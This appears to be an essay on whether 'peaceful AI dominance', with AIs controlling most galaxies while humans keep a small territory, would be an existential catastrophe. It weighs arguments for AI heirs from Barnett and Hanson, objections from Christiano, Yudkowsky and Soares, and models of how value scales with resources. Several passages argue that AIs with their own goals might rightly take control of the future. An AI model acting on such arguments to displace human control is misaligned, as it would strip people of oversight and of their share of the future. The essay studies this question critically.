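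Barnett thinks this prospect troubles people mostly because they are loyal to the human species. He prefers a cosmopolitan view, on which AIs with their own goals deserve control over the future just as human children do. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of brief forum posts, he predicts that even AIs whose preferences differ from ours will probably be conscious and share human moral concepts. He would happily give them legal rights and some control over the future, as he would with children who did not share his exact values.

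Barnett also compares humans today to the aristocrats of the eighteenth century, who could in theory have held back the industrial revolution and kept their dominance for a few more decades. But their individual interests did not always match those of their class. Many gained from industrial reform, and some became industrialists. Over time, he says, they came to value the well-being of others above the supremacy of their own class. He expects people to eventually accept AIs in a similar way, although he admits that his view is extremely unpopular at present.

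Neither the comparison to aristocrats nor the one to children quite fits. An aristocrat who lost his rank still had a place in a society that was growing richer and freer, and his grandchildren could rise again, whereas people under peaceful AI dominance might keep one star, with no say over the rest and no way to regain control. Children usually take over because their parents grow old and die, but in this scenario humans live beside their heirs for billions of years. Giving heirs "some control" is also much less than giving them nearly all of it. Barnett's cosmopolitanism is a good reason not to treat conscious AIs as mere property, but one can accept it and still want humans to keep a large share of control.

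In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person code for behaviour, and says that for at least ten thousand years most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA. In his view, people are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, law and inquiry, and AIs that help build better AIs will tend to pass those tendencies on.

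Hanson thinks people who fear AIs are misapplying an instinct. Evolution made creatures wary of rivals who live alongside them, but indulgent towards their own descendants, however different. He imagines someone who wants to stop anyone from leaving Earth, in case the people in space come to outnumber and overpower those at home. He says it makes no sense to take Earth's side against people in space before there are any.

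Hanson defends this use of "descendant" in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. He accepts that if you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are technically your descendants too, though not very valuable ones, because they share few features with you and soon stop moving. He argues that the descendants most worth indulging inherit many of your features, need support, do little harm to other descendants, and seem likely to reproduce and spread widely. He thinks advanced AIs will do well by these standards.

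Readers replied that people rarely care about descendants simply for being descendants, and instead love particular people and value traits such as the capacity for humanlike experience. The pebbles seem to support this objection. If descent can be worth almost nothing, then AIs must be worthy heirs because of what they inherit or do, and Hanson's criteria mostly concern how well a lineage spreads. He has since told the podcast host Daniel Faggella that a successor must be adaptive, but a lineage could be very adaptive and still be miserable.

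The instinct he describes is also less reassuring once AIs exist. In the space example, he allows that promoting your own side might make sense after both sides coexist. Under peaceful AI dominance, humans and AIs coexist for as long as humans last, so the AIs are humanity's rivals for the same galaxies as well as its descendants.

### Whether humans would do any better

A mediocre AI future is a great loss only if humans would probably have done much better, which Barnett doubts. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024), he compares AIs that share human preferences, which he calls aligned, with AIs that do not. He reasons from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. On this view, it does not matter whether the beings whose preferences are satisfied share human tastes. AIs will probably satisfy their own preferences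 either way, so aligning them does not obviously improve the outcome.

Alignment would be an improvement if it made conscious life more common. Barnett sees little reason to expect aligned AIs to be more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones, because both would learn from similar human data. He finds it more plausible that AIs with human preferences would be keener to create conscious beings, but he still considers this argument weak because few humans have such a wish. Apart from having children, he says, people mostly create conscious creatures for other purposes, such as food. Many would also rather preserve wild nature than cover it with data centres, even if these could support immense numbers of conscious AIs.

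Barnett expects people with aligned AIs to spend their new wealth mainly on comfort for themselves and their families. Consciousness would arise largely as a by-product of economic activity, and he sees no reason to expect human consumption to produce more of it than AI consumption would. He concludes that, from a total utilitarian view, alignment is plausibly about neutral, though it could turn out good or bad. If he is right, peaceful AI dominance would do little to reduce the future's expected value and would meet neither threshold for an existential catastrophe.

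A comment under Barnett's essay disputes the focus on by-products. The commenter expects nearly all value to come from people who deliberately try to create it, because computing power devoted to good lives can hold far more value than the same power devoted to production. This would not require most people to care about creating value. Suppose people who want to do as much good as possible own a tenth of all resources, and people competing for status own the rest. The status seekers might pay very high prices for land on Earth or the best-looking stars but have little interest in raw computing power, so the altruists could buy most of it cheaply.

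A hypothetical example illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose a unit of resources creates 100 units of value if someone devotes it to good lives, and 1 unit otherwise. If humans devote 10% of their resources to good lives, they average 10.9 units of value per unit of resources. If AIs devote 1%, they average 1.99, which is 82% less than humans. If AIs devote nothing, they average 1, which is 91% less than humans. If AIs devote 10%, as humans do, there is no loss. By-products contribute only 0.9 of the 10.9 units in the human case, so Barnett's point about economic activity hardly affects the result.

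Barnett replied that AIs could care more than humans do about creating good lives, since humans care little about it and AIs will have learned human moral concepts. The commenter thought that selfishness and a lack of moral reflection would limit humans and AIs about equally. They disagree about what share of their resources AIs would deliberately spend on creating good lives, compared with humans. Neither has data on this, and it may be the most important unknown in the debate about heirs.

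### Caring about AIs without trusting their goals

Barnett quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who thinks people are too quick to compare AIs to children and that corporations are just as accurate a comparison. In Christiano's example, an automated PepsiCo might spread throughout the universe and pursue some strange analogue of profit. Barnett answers that his sympathy for AIs does not come mainly from the comparison with children, although he uses it elsewhere. He adds that even an AI with PepsiCo's goals could be conscious and enjoy achieving them.

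Christiano's main point is that people confuse whether an AI deserves good treatment with whether the universe would be better if it achieved its goals. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment even if giving it control of a galaxy would be terrible. He worries that compassionate people who argue for the welfare of AIs will also, without meaning to, argue for letting AIs do whatever they choose.

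Developers could make this confusion worse by optimising AIs to seem sympathetic. Christiano imagines a PepsiCo-like AI that is better than humans at seeming human, so that anyone who doubts it looks like a moral monster. This is also a problem for Nesov's condition, because if AIs shape what people read and whom they talk to, human endorsement may show only that the AIs are persuasive.

Christiano thinks that some unaligned AIs would be acceptable heirs. He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned future is worth 100, a good successor's future must be worth more than 90. Giving such an AI control would therefore lose less than 10% of the value of the aligned future, which is far too little to count as an existential catastrophe.

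To show that good successors could exist, Christiano describes a plan he calls insane. Humans simulate an Earth-like planet until evolution produces a civilisation. When this civilisation is almost as mature as ours, they show it the real world and give it control. The simulated people come from roughly the same process as we do, so their goals are probably about as good as ours. The simulators can also check whether these people are nice enough to make a similar offer to someone else. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect be swapping worlds, which Christiano thinks would be much better for everyone than each accepting a 10% risk of extinction.

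The example supports the claim that an heir can be good without anyone aligning it. It is much weaker evidence about AIs that companies train to sell services, because the process that produces them is nothing like the one that produced humans.

Christiano tentatively guessed that unaligned AIs pursuing their own goals might recover 25% of the expected value that we would lose by building them. He added that further thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. If AIs recovered 25% and the rest were lost, the 75% loss would meet the 50% threshold but not the 90% one.

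Even if people could build an AI that would probably be a good successor, he would prefer an aligned AI because it preserves options. People with an aligned AI could take as long as they liked to decide what to do, and could then fill the universe with strange minds if that seemed best. Under peaceful AI dominance, people would lose that choice, and the result would depend on whether the AIs reason well about what to do.

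### How a small omission could ruin the future

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks a good successor is very unlikely to arise by accident. In *Value is Fragile*, he says that a future without detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He would be glad to see a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand, but without that inheritance he expects something dull and pointless.

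Yudkowsky gives examples of minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find a single excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that cared about feelings, but not about what the feelings refer to, might feel that it had made a great discovery or found the perfect lover without doing either. A mind that did not value experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he is not certain such a mind is possible.

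How fragile value is depends on how its parts combine. Suppose ten things matter, and a future gets a score from 0 to 1 on each. If overall value is the average of the scores, a future with nine perfect scores and one zero is worth 0.9, but if it is their product, that future is worth 0. Small shortfalls also compound when the scores are multiplied, so a future that scores 0.9 on everything is worth only about 0.35.

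The examples make multiplication plausible for consciousness, since a universe without conscious beings seems to have little value however many discoveries its machines make. They are less convincing for boredom, because a mind that replays a wonderful experience forever is still enjoying it, and someone who thinks only pleasure matters may see nothing wrong with that.

Yudkowsky also argues that AIs would not discover the missing values on their own. An efficient agent explores only until further searching stops being useful, and then repeats the best option it has found. Evolution happened to give humans a desire for novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky's standard illustration is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have no reason to consider that goal a mistake.

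Nate Soares, another researcher who expects advanced AI to go badly, similarly argues in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that the wish for all minds to flourish is a human one, which AIs will not share unless people work out how to give it to them. He would still count it as a win if weird minds filled the future with their own weird fun. In one of his parables, humans meet the drones of an Ant Queen who would like to kill them and use their resources. The humans ask whether sentient beings naturally respect each other, and the drones reply that such respect is a human trait.

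Soares also imagines an AI that fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are very complex, because no two puppets ever say the same thing, but neither the puppets nor the AI can feel anything. His AI kills everyone first, which peaceful AI dominance rules out, but AIs that had acquired their galaxies legally could put on the same shows. The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a complex future must be valuable. It is not evidence that real AIs would want puppet shows, and Soares says he is trying to state his position, not argue for it.

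Barnett, Yudkowsky and Soares all welcome strange heirs in principle, but they disagree about what AIs will want. Barnett thinks that training on human writing makes goals like maximizing paperclips unlikely, because that writing is full of ideas about what is valuable. Yudkowsky wrote his essay before companies trained AIs on enormous amounts of human text, and Barnett's point makes it less plausible that an AI would have random goals. But Barnett concedes that an AI could learn human concepts without adopting human preferences.

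If value is so fragile that a slight difference in values is enough to ruin a future someone else has optimised intensely, this should be true between humans too. A universe that perfectly realised one person's ideals might be nearly worthless to a neighbour whose ideals differ slightly. The expected value of a human-directed future would then be low, so AI dominance would destroy less. Yudkowsky might reply that humans share the essential values, such as boredom and concern for real experience, and differ only about details. That seems right for boredom, but people's disagreements about religion or the treatment of animals don't look like details.

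### Three ways the value could be missing

An AI-run universe could lack value because nobody in it is conscious, because conscious beings spend their lives on worthless aims, or because many of them suffer. Evidence that AIs will avoid one of these failures may have no bearing on whether they will avoid the others.

Barnett argues that consciousness may not be especially rare. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness has arguably evolved more than once. He adds that most theories of consciousness do not rely on anything unique to biology. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when a system makes it widely available to many specialised processes at once, and a machine could do that.

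The octopus comparison is useful but limited. Octopuses and humans both have nervous systems that evolved to control bodies in a dangerous world. Barnett expects similar pressures on AIs that must perform well in complex physical environments, but many AIs may never work in such environments. And if minds without consciousness were cheaper to run, competition between AIs might favour them.

Someone could avoid this problem by holding that satisfied preferences are good even if nobody feels anything, and Barnett notes that consciousness should matter less on such a view. But Soares's puppet shows would then count as a success, because the AI got what it wanted. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the view.

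The issue is different if the AIs are conscious and contented but care only about paperclips. Barnett compares their aim to a human's desire for a luxury wristwatch, which has little moral importance in itself but can satisfy a person who does matter. A happy paperclip maker has as good a life as an equally happy poet if pleasure is the only good, but is missing most of a good life if that also requires friendship, knowledge or worthwhile achievement. The essay *Posthuman multiculturalism* recommends that people learn to appreciate alien and posthuman societies as unique sources of value, much as they learn to appreciate other human cultures. It suggests that some principles might still be inviolable, such as not causing excessive suffering.

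Suffering is the only one of these failures that could make the future worse than an empty universe. Pain evolved to guide the behaviour of many animals, so it may be a simple and effective way to guide other agents too. AIs that needed vast numbers of worker minds might therefore make them capable of pain. Humans probably evolved empathy because they had to live with each other, and a dominant AI might have no comparable reason to care how its workers felt.

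Nesov expects AIs to treat humans tolerably because AIs will have no use for them. That reason does not apply to worker minds, which would be useful and so in much the same position as farm animals.

A small risk of widespread suffering can change whether peaceful AI dominance counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the expected value of the future was 50 before the AIs took over, and that extinction has a value of 0.

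| What the AIs' universe is like | Chance | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consciousness | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Conscious but dull | 25% | 20 | 5 |
| Rich and happy | 25% | 80 | 20 |
| Widespread suffering | 5% | −100 | −5 |

The expected score is 20, a loss of 60%, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe by the 50% threshold. If the 5% chance of suffering became an extra 5% chance of no consciousness, the score would be 25, exactly at the threshold. If suffering were certain, the loss would be 150 points, three times the loss from extinction. The human-directed future also carries a risk of suffering, since people already keep animals in terrible conditions, and a fair estimate of the starting figure would have to include that risk.

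### Three test cases

**Unconscious AIs that create happy beings.** Greaves raises this possibility in a footnote, and it shows that AIs could be good stewards without having feelings of their own. Soares should not object, because the happy beings would be there to enjoy the future. The difficulty is explaining why unconscious AIs would create them. Yudkowsky argues that valuable things appear because a goal system that values them works to create them, so the AIs' goals would need to include some concern for others' welfare.

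The amount of concern also matters. If the AIs devoted 1% of the cosmic endowment to happy beings, that would be about 40 million galaxies. But if value grows in proportion to resources, 99% of the possible value would still be missing. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on what humans would have done with the endowment. Compared with the value humans would have created, the loss is 98% if they would have used half the endowment well, but a third if they would have used 1.5% of it well.

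**Conscious AIs with alien aims.** Enormous numbers of AIs might take deep pleasure in arranging matter into patterns that humans find pointless. This future might be better than anything humans would have built if only pleasure matters, but it could be a poor substitute if a good life requires more. Nesov would probably not count these AIs as part of humanity's future, and Ord would count them only if they could respond to moral reasons.

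It also matters how many of the AIs are conscious, not just whether the ones in charge are. In Soares's parable, the queen is sentient, but the drones are confused by a question about whether they are. If one contented mind ruled a galaxy of unconscious machines, the galaxy would contain hardly any well-being.

**AIs that learn from human culture and then drift** start with recognisably human concerns, but their aims change as they revise themselves and build successors. This case is closest to how companies train AIs now. Nesov thinks even a slight regard for humanity could last indefinitely, but only if the AIs are competent and coordinated enough to prevent unintended drift among their descendants.

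Human values have also drifted a great deal over the centuries, and a human-directed future lasting billions of years would leave plenty of time for further change. Some of that change is harmless. A Stone Age hunter might be appalled to learn that most people no longer hunt or live in caves, until he found out that they have better food and shelter. If AIs' values drifted only in this way, and they found new forms of friendship or beauty that we can't imagine, little would be lost.

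The worrying kind of drift is one in which AIs stop caring about experience or other minds. Yudkowsky points out that a change is an improvement only by some standard, and that the relevant standard exists in human brains. If AIs lost it, they would not want it back. Under peaceful AI dominance, humans would survive and keep the standard, but would lack the power to apply it beyond their own small territory.

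### Recent work on AI sentience and inherited values

Philosophers now ask how the possibility of AI sentience would affect plans for controlling AI. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating unaligned AIs that threaten humanity and mistreating AIs that merit moral consideration. They think it will be extremely hard to avoid both if people create AIs that merit such consideration.

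This makes the human-directed future look less secure as a standard of comparison. If the AIs working in that future are sentient and would prefer to live otherwise, human control could involve mistreatment on an enormous scale. A future in which AIs owned themselves and much else might be better. But Bradley and Saad's conclusion is about what follows if AIs merit moral consideration, and we would still need to find out whether they do.

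The evidence on whether AIs would inherit human values is also suggestive but not decisive. Nesov thinks training may give AIs a slight concern for human welfare, but using billions of galaxies well would require much more.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which responds in part to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers what happens if AIs' motivations are quite alien. The essay acknowledges that alien motivations make it harder for humans to predict what an AI will do in an unfamiliar case. But it cites the degree of alignment in current systems, and machine learning's broader success at handling inputs unlike those in training, as some reassurance.

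How AIs behave now is relevant evidence about safety, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could count as heirs, because an AI can behave well towards its users for years without revealing what it would do with a galaxy that nobody else wanted. Owning a galaxy is also further from anything in training than the situations in which people have tested AIs so far.

The most favourable recent argument for AI heirs is in a June 2026 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, published in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. The essay considers deliberately handing over decisions to AIs that pursue what is good, and responds to the worry that the result would be alien to human values. He argues that the future will probably be far from ideal anyway, so a handover only has to be better than the alternative, and that human values are likely to change dramatically over long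 periods whoever is in charge. He adds that on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what we would want if we were ideally reflective, so AIs that discovered it might not be so alien.

He also suggests a deal in which current values govern the region of space around us, while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. The resulting division of ownership might look just like peaceful AI dominance, with humans living comfortably at home and AIs running nearly everything else. But the AIs in his proposal would have the distant galaxies because they were trying to do good with them, whereas under peaceful AI dominance they might have them only because they had outcompeted humans economically.

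## How much of the future's value depends on a share of the universe

If humans kept the region around the Sun and AIs took everything beyond it, humanity would lose almost all of its potential value or almost none, depending on how value grows with resources. The argument from lost potential assumes that most of the future's potential value depends on what happens to the cosmic endowment. This is true if twice as many galaxies allow twice as much good, but it may not be if value levels off, because a happy civilisation around one star could then already have most of the value available.

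This question is separate from whether AIs would do anything worthwhile with their galaxies. Except where noted, the calculations below assume that nothing good or bad happens in those galaxies and that humans make good use of whatever they keep.

### Linear value

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, quantified the linear case by estimating how many lives go unlived while nobody uses the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it has about 10^13 stars, that very advanced computers could perform 10^42 operations per second with each star's resources, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations per second. Each star could then support 10^25 minds, and the whole supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 lives go unlived, or about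 10^29 every second.

Anyone who doubts that a simulation could be a person can use Bostrom's lower figure, which assumes that each star supports 10 billion biological humans. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would still prevent more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures might seem to be a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do now could delay settlement only by years or decades. For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

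By this reckoning, peaceful AI dominance would be much worse than a delay, because humans would never settle any star but the Sun. If they all lived as simulations, the Sun could support 10^25 people, a hundred times as many as the biological humans that the entire supercluster could support. But the same technology would work at every other star, so humans would still have only a tiny fraction of the lives they could have had.

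The supercluster is a small part of what a civilisation could reach. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online discussion of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, all the resources within reach could support at least 10^58 emulated human lives.

Bostrom says one need not be a utilitarian to accept the argument. A good life might require friendship, a noble character or an appreciation of beauty as well as pleasure. The argument assumes that a person's welfare does not count for less because many other happy people exist or because it comes later, but he thinks even these conditions can be relaxed. Someone might value diversity, for example, and think that each extra billion people add less of it than the last. Leaving galaxies unused would still be an enormous loss if some other large part of the future's value did not diminish in this way.

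On a linear view, the loss is near-total even if humans would have wasted most of the universe. Suppose that humans with all 4 × 10^20 stars in the endowment would have used only a billionth of them well. That is 4 × 10^11 stars, or four galaxies' worth, so if humans were left with one star, more than 99.9999999% of the value would still be lost. If they were left with the Milky Way, 75% would be lost.

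### Common-sense utopia

Many people would find these losses hard to take seriously, because a future around one star could be so good. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people are alive at any time. They are free to live on Earth or beyond it and to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science keeps advancing, bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little.

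To most people, this sounds at least close to the best that could happen. MacAskill and Assadi report that, by their own common-sense intuitions, a 0.1% chance of a better future, however good, and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction would not be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. On a linear view, the gamble is far better, because a 0.1% chance of 4 × 10^20 well-used stars is worth as much as 4 × 10^17 of them for certain.

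Bounded value is one way to respect the intuition. MacAskill and Assadi write a simple version as

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

where each v is one person's lifetime wellbeing and f is a function that always rises but never passes a ceiling. One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. If total wellbeing, measured in suitable units, is 1, then V is 0.76. Doubling it to 2 raises V to 0.96, and doubling it again to 4 raises V to 0.999. More happy people always make the world better, but eventually by amounts too small to matter.

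A ceiling on value also helps with the St Petersburg game, a betting puzzle that offers ever larger prizes at ever smaller odds, so that its expected payoff is infinite. If value has no limit, it seems one should give up any amount to play. A ceiling avoids this conclusion because no prize is then large enough to justify a large sacrifice for a minute chance of winning it.

However, preferring common-sense utopia to the 0.1% gamble implies only that this utopia is worth at least 0.1, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 100. A linear view would put its value far lower, but a value of 0.1 would still mean losing 99.9% of the value of the best future. To conclude that common-sense utopia has more than half that value, one would have to prefer it to a coin toss between the best future and extinction. Many people would, but this is a separate judgement, and they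 would need some idea of how good the best future could be.

Someone can also refuse such gambles while believing that value is linear. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, notes that a person can think an outcome or a gamble is better and still think it would be wrong to choose it, perhaps because nobody has the right to take such risks with other people's lives. The essay also mentions evidence that people are often insensitive to scale when deciding how much to give to charity. If so, their feeling that one happy solar system is nearly as good as billions of happy galaxies may reflect difficulty with large numbers.

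Peaceful AI dominance could provide much of what makes common-sense utopia attractive, including its hundred billion happy people, though they might have less freedom. Both outcomes would use a negligible fraction of the universe for human purposes.

### Easygoing and fussy views

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view "easygoing" if a wide range of likely futures would come close to the best one, and "fussy" if very few would. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways things might go. A future that scores above 0.5 is "mostly great". As a rough guide, a view is fussy if less than 1% of futures would be mostly great, assuming people make no more deliberate effort to bring about the best outcomes than they do today.

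On linear views, a mostly great future must use most of the available resources, and probably must use them in a narrow range of ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that the best uses of matter and energy produce far more value than nearly all others, because a few experiences seem to be far better than the rest. Dostoevsky wrote that one might give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that he would really have made the trade, but they see no reason to think human brains have come close to the best possible experiences.

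If they are right, a human-directed future could also fall far short of the best one. On a linear view, control of the endowment would be necessary for a mostly great future but far from sufficient.

A future can score low without being bleak. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that describing a future as worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one makes it sound hollow or neutral. Even without all its harm and pain, our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. People living under peaceful AI dominance could therefore be right to think their lives are wonderful, even if the linear view is correct.

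### What one star and one galaxy are worth

Value could also grow with the logarithm of resources, which is a middle position between linear and bounded value. Each tenfold increase in resources would then add the same amount of value, so going from a thousand stars to ten thousand would be as good as going from a million galaxies to ten million.

The table compares these views for humans who keep one star or one galaxy. Each score is a percentage of the value humans would achieve with the whole endowment. If humans have n stars out of N, the linear score is n/N and the logarithmic score is log(1 + n)/log(1 + N). For bounded value, the table uses the function n/(n + h), which approaches a ceiling of 1 as n grows. Here h is the number of stars needed to get halfway to the ceiling, so when h is small, a few stars are enough to get close to it.

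| How value grows | One star | One galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 part in 4 × 10^20 | 1 part in 4 billion |
| Logarithmic in stars | 1.5% | 53% |
| Bounded, halfway at a tenth of a star | 91% | almost 100% |
| Bounded, halfway at a million stars | 0.0001% | 99.999% |
| Bounded, halfway at a million galaxies | 1 part in 10^17 | 0.0001% |

Whether any of these is an existential catastrophe depends on what people could have expected before the AIs took over. Suppose there was a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance that humans would use the whole endowment well. The expected score is then 50 on every row. If humans keep one star, they lose practically everything on the linear view and 97% on the logarithmic one. On the view with the lowest ceiling, the score rises from 50 to 91, so peaceful AI dominance is a large improvement on that expectation.

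The difference between keeping a star and keeping a galaxy also matters greatly on some views and not at all on others. On the linear view, both are negligible. On the logarithmic view, keeping the Milky Way turns a near-total loss into a slight gain, because a galaxy is more than halfway from one star to the whole endowment in powers of ten. If value has a ceiling and a million stars are enough to get halfway to it, keeping the Milky Way turns a near-total loss into a large gain, because the score rises from 50 to almost 100.

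The logarithmic scores are less reliable than they look because they depend on what one counts. If value grows with the logarithm of the number of people, and each star supports 10 billion people, one star scores 33% and one galaxy scores 69%. Someone who says that value is logarithmic therefore has to say at what scale extra resources begin to matter less, just as someone who says that value has a ceiling has to say where it is.

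MacAskill and Moorhouse don't examine in detail views like the logarithmic one, on which value grows ever more slowly but without limit. They think such views have most of the problems of bounded views and, like the linear view, tend to favour extreme gambles. But the endowment within our universe is finite, so the logarithmic view is a useful intermediate case.

### Problems with a ceiling

The easiest way to deny that peaceful AI dominance loses much value is to argue that the future's value has a low ceiling. But MacAskill and Assadi think bounded views have serious problems, one of which would make a low ceiling useless for this argument.

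If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, how much good people can do depends on how much good exists elsewhere. The happiness of ancient societies, or of aliens nobody will ever meet, would then affect what people ought to do today, which MacAskill and Assadi find absurd.

Applying the formula n/(n + h) to the universe as a whole would also make the view linear in practice. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can reach, and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Suppose the rest of the universe already contains a million times as much wellbeing as the cosmic endowment could support. Then, whatever the value of h, one galaxy would provide one four-billionth of the benefit of 4 billion galaxies, to within one part in a million.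 Losing nearly all the galaxies would therefore mean losing nearly all the good that humanity could have added.

To avoid this, one can apply the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On this version of the view, what happens inside the bubble matters in the same way however many other bubbles there are. But this version can rank one option above another even when the other gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. It also seems strange that, on an impartial view, the value of a good would depend on who produced it.

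Suffering poses a further problem. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an "infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. A risky technology could painlessly prevent it, but might instead make it ten times as large. It seems plausible that people should use the technology only if the chance of the larger infernotopia is below 10%, which would mean that ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad. They conclude that there is no limit to how bad suffering can be, though there may be a limit to how good happiness can be.

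If a happy solar system is already close to the upper limit on value, but there is no limit to how bad suffering can be, then even a tiny risk of vast suffering can outweigh a very good future. By one estimate, about 10^22 star systems are reachable. A chance of more than about one in 10^22 that someone will devote all of them to misery would then outweigh the good in common-sense utopia, and human extinction would be better in expectation than survival. Few people who favor bounded value because it sounds moderate would welcome this conclusion.

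Even if suffering has a floor too, the result depends on how good and bad things combine. If we evaluate happiness and suffering separately and then add the results, a little suffering can cancel out a great deal of happiness. Suppose one happy star system gets more than halfway to the ceiling, and one miserable star system gets equally far towards the floor. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a civilisation across 10^22 stars would then not be mostly great if it devoted one star system's worth of resources to bad ends. That is the same proportion as four millionths of a cent out of the world's current wealth of about $400 trillion.

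If we instead subtract suffering from happiness first and apply the ceiling to what remains, the view is easygoing, but small changes can make a huge difference to the future's value. If happiness and suffering exactly balanced across millions of galaxies, the whole future would be no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one more star would make this future nearly as good as possible, even though almost nothing about it would have changed.

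These problems matter for peaceful AI dominance because we have so far assumed that the AIs' galaxies contain nothing bad. Without that assumption, on most versions of the bounded view, human comfort is no longer enough to rule out an existential catastrophe. The AIs would own some 4 × 10^20 stars, and one or two star systems full of suffering could cancel all the value of the human settlement. A person could accept a low limit on the value of happiness and still think it extremely important who controls the rest of the universe, mainly to prevent cruelty there.

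MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that easygoing views are unlikely to be right. The objections show that a low ceiling on value is hard to fit into a tidy theory. But the linear view has implications that many people find just as hard to believe, such as preferring a tiny chance of a universe full of happy people to the certainty of wonderful lives for a hundred billion people. Neither view should be treated as established.

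### Being unsure which view is right

One response to this uncertainty is to average the scores. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with three equally likely views. One is unbounded, one has both a ceiling and a floor, and one has only a ceiling. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the others, so its average is about 0.53. It would then lose a little under half the value of the best feasible future.

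But the averaging assumes that the best future is equally good on every view. Suppose instead that the best future is a thousand times better if the linear view is true than if a bounded view is. The average then falls to less than 0.2% of the best possible, with no change in confidence in the linear view.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the history of astronomy to argue against assigning the best future the same value on every view. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best future's value is fixed, this discovery should have made someone care less than a billionth as much about what the linear view implied for any ordinary choice. It seems odd for a view on which size matters to lose influence because the universe is larger than expected.

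They tentatively favour methods of comparing moral theories on which more is at stake if value is unbounded, at least when choosing between futures better than extinction. They also say that such comparisons are too difficult to support strong conclusions. Still, their tentative view is a reason not to dismiss the loss of the galaxies just because one thinks value is probably bounded.

### Self-interest fills up faster than moral aims

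So far the question has been how good the future would be from an impartial point of view. Another question is how much people would mind losing the universe, given what they want for themselves and for the world.

Economists describe some preferences as quasilinear. MacAskill and Assadi write them as

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what a person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on moral goals. The function f flattens out, because a tenth house adds less to a person's life than the first. The function g is roughly a straight line, because saving a tenth child does as much good as saving the first. A person with such preferences looks after themselves first, and once they are comfortable enough, spends everything else on moral goals.

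Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives an example with a similar structure. Ten billion people have $10,000 each. They benefit less and less from each extra dollar spent on basic goods, but they value another good linearly, so each extra dollar spent on it is worth as much as the last. Once someone has spent $400 on basics, another dollar is worth the same on either good, so each person spends the remaining $9,600 on the other good. Someone with $10 billion would still spend only $400 on basics. As people get richer, their linear preferences, however weak, determine how they spend almost all of their money.

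If moral goals are linear and self-interest is not, we would expect very rich people to give away nearly everything, but so far they do not. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, estimates that billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. People also rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that some charities do far more good per dollar than others. This looks more like setting aside a fixed share for good causes than like quasilinear preferences.

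Self-interested desires might also have no limit. Bostrom observed in 2003 that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money, but he thought advanced technology could change this by letting people buy greater mental powers and much longer lives. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. Others might want to collect galaxies as people now collect stamps, or to have a larger monument than their rival's. Even purely selfish people with such desires would lose nearly everything under peaceful AI dominance.

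### Dividing the universe

People who want a comfortable home hardly need to compete with people who want to do as much good as possible. In *Moral Trade*, Ord describes how people with different moral views can make exchanges that each side thinks improve the world. *Convergence and Compromise* applies the idea to space. In its example, one group turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, while total utilitarians take every other galaxy and fill it with as much wellbeing as they can. Each group gets a future that is nearly perfect by its own standards.

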